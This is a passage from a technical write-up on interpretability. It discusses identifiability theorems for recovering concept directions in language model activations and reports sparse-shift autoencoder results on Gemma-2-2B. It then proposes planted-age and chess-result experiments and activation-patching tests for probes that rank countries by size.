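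For example, suppose size and fame are independent, follow bell curves of equal width, and combine linearly. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives "size plus fame" and "size minus fame", suitably scaled. These new quantities are also independent, follow bell curves and combine linearly, so no amount of data favours the original pair. Singling out size and fame requires a stronger assumption that rules out the rotation.

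Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use sparsity. They take pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts and subtract one text's activations from the other's. They then look for a set of directions that reproduces all these differences using as few directions per pair as possible. Their theorem guarantees that this finds the true directions, apart from their order, length and sign, under four conditions:

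- Each concept has a direction, and a text's activations are the sum of these directions, weighted by the concepts' values.
- The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than entries in the activations.
- For any two of these concepts, some pairs of texts change one and leave the other exactly the same.
- The amounts of change vary continuously, with no fixed ratio between concepts.

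The researcher also has to set the number of directions and the sparsity correctly. The theorem excludes the rotation because the original axes give the sparsest description. If one pair of texts differs only in size and another differs only in fame, describing each difference takes one number on the original axes and two on the rotated ones.

Language models meet these conditions only in part. They represent many concepts as directions, but they represent weekdays as a circle and some quantities as curves. The third condition is harder to meet for rankings. Almost no two countries have exactly the same area or population, so almost every pair differs in all such quantities. A researcher would have to write texts that state the values and deliberately hold some of them fixed.

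Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B. The scores below measure how well the recovered directions correlate with known concepts, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Sparse differences | Standard sparse autoencoder | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, one concept changes (language) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| True and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
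| Refusing requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Flattering the user | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The method did much better than a standard sparse autoencoder on word pairs that Joshi and colleagues built to have correlated concepts, where the theorem should matter most. On ordinary text its advantage was small, and labelled probes outperformed it.

The theorem in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) doesn't require linearity, but it does require known classes, such as sharks and turtles, that involve different sets of concepts. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) proves that the first principal component recovers a concept's direction if someone has chosen examples in which that concept varies and clearly stands out from the noise. The bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the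 number of examples. This result supports using well-chosen adjectives to find sentiment.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximately linear form for activations from the way language models learn to predict the next token. In this form, activations are roughly a weighted sum of the log probabilities of concepts. The paper defines a concept as a variable with separate values, so a continuous quantity such as size would first have to be divided into steps. Many different sets of concepts could produce the same activations, so the paper adds sparsity to choose between them.

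Even a perfect theorem would not establish which concept each direction represents. If a search recovered 100 directions, each of which could point either way, the researcher would have 200 candidates for the concept of size. Eight labelled comparisons would be enough to choose one if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. A probe with 768 free weights needs far more, so it is best to use identification and labels together.

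### Testing with a planted order

A ranking constraint helps if it finds the intended concept where salience alone leads to a different one. Nobody appears to have published a test of this for rankings. The test proposed below extends the experiments that planted random words and opinions in prompts about truth.

Each prompt would state a made-up age before asking about size, as in "In this story, Kenya is 412 years old. The size of Kenya is". In every list of eight countries, the researcher would assign the ages so that the older country is the larger one in exactly 14 of the 28 pairs. Size and age then have a Kendall's tau of 0, so a probe can't score well on one by tracking the other. Repeating the age several times in the prompt would make it more salient.

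The researcher would compare four probes on the same normalised activations:

| Probe | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random direction | Chance under the same scoring |
| First principal component | Salience alone |
| CCR | Salience and the ranking loss |
| Direction from the smallest country to the largest | Two labels |

The smallest and largest countries would also set the direction of the other three probes, and the scores would exclude both countries. The original CCR experiments lacked these controls.

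As age becomes more salient, the first principal component should switch from size to age at some point. If CCR switches at the same point, its loss has added nothing. This is the likely result, because CCR's losses treat any two orders alike. If CCR still finds size after the first principal component has switched, that would be evidence that the loss helps, though the loss might be lower for size only because of how the sizes are spaced.

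A test of transitivity needs a rival concept, planted in the prompts, that violates it. The researcher could add invented chess results to pairwise prompts, such as "Kenya beat Malta at chess. Is Kenya larger than Malta?", followed by "Yes" or "No". With seven countries, each would beat three others and lose to three, which makes 14 of the 35 groups of three circular, the largest possible number.

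A probe that follows the chess results can satisfy the CCS loss and antisymmetry perfectly, but it breaks transitivity 14 times in each list. The researcher would train one probe with the transitivity penalty and one without it, and test both on new lists. Forty training lists would give 1,680 questions, enough to stop a probe with 768 weights from fitting almost any pattern of answers. If only the probe with the penalty answers by size, transitivity has ruled out a more salient rival. As a control, the researcher could make the chess results form a proper ranking, and then the penalty shouldn't help.

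### Changing the direction that the probe found

The researcher still needs to test whether the model uses the direction when it compares countries. CCR reads the last layer, where changing the activations is too late to affect a comparison, because the model then only converts them into word probabilities. The researcher would need to repeat the search in an earlier layer, at the country's name.

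The test would replace Kenya's value along the direction with Russia's and leave the rest of Kenya's activations unchanged. Earlier tests on numeric properties worked in a similar way. Using a real country's value keeps the change within the normal range, which matters if the scale is curved. The model would then answer three questions:

- "Is Kenya larger than Brazil?" should move towards "Yes".
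- "Is Kenya smaller than Brazil?" should move towards "No". If both answers move towards "Yes", the direction affects agreement in general and not size.
- "Is Kenya older than Brazil?", with made-up ages in the prompt, should stay the same. If it changes too, the direction may carry a general scale that the model uses for several quantities.

An equally large change along a random direction would show how much the answers move when the activations change for no particular reason.
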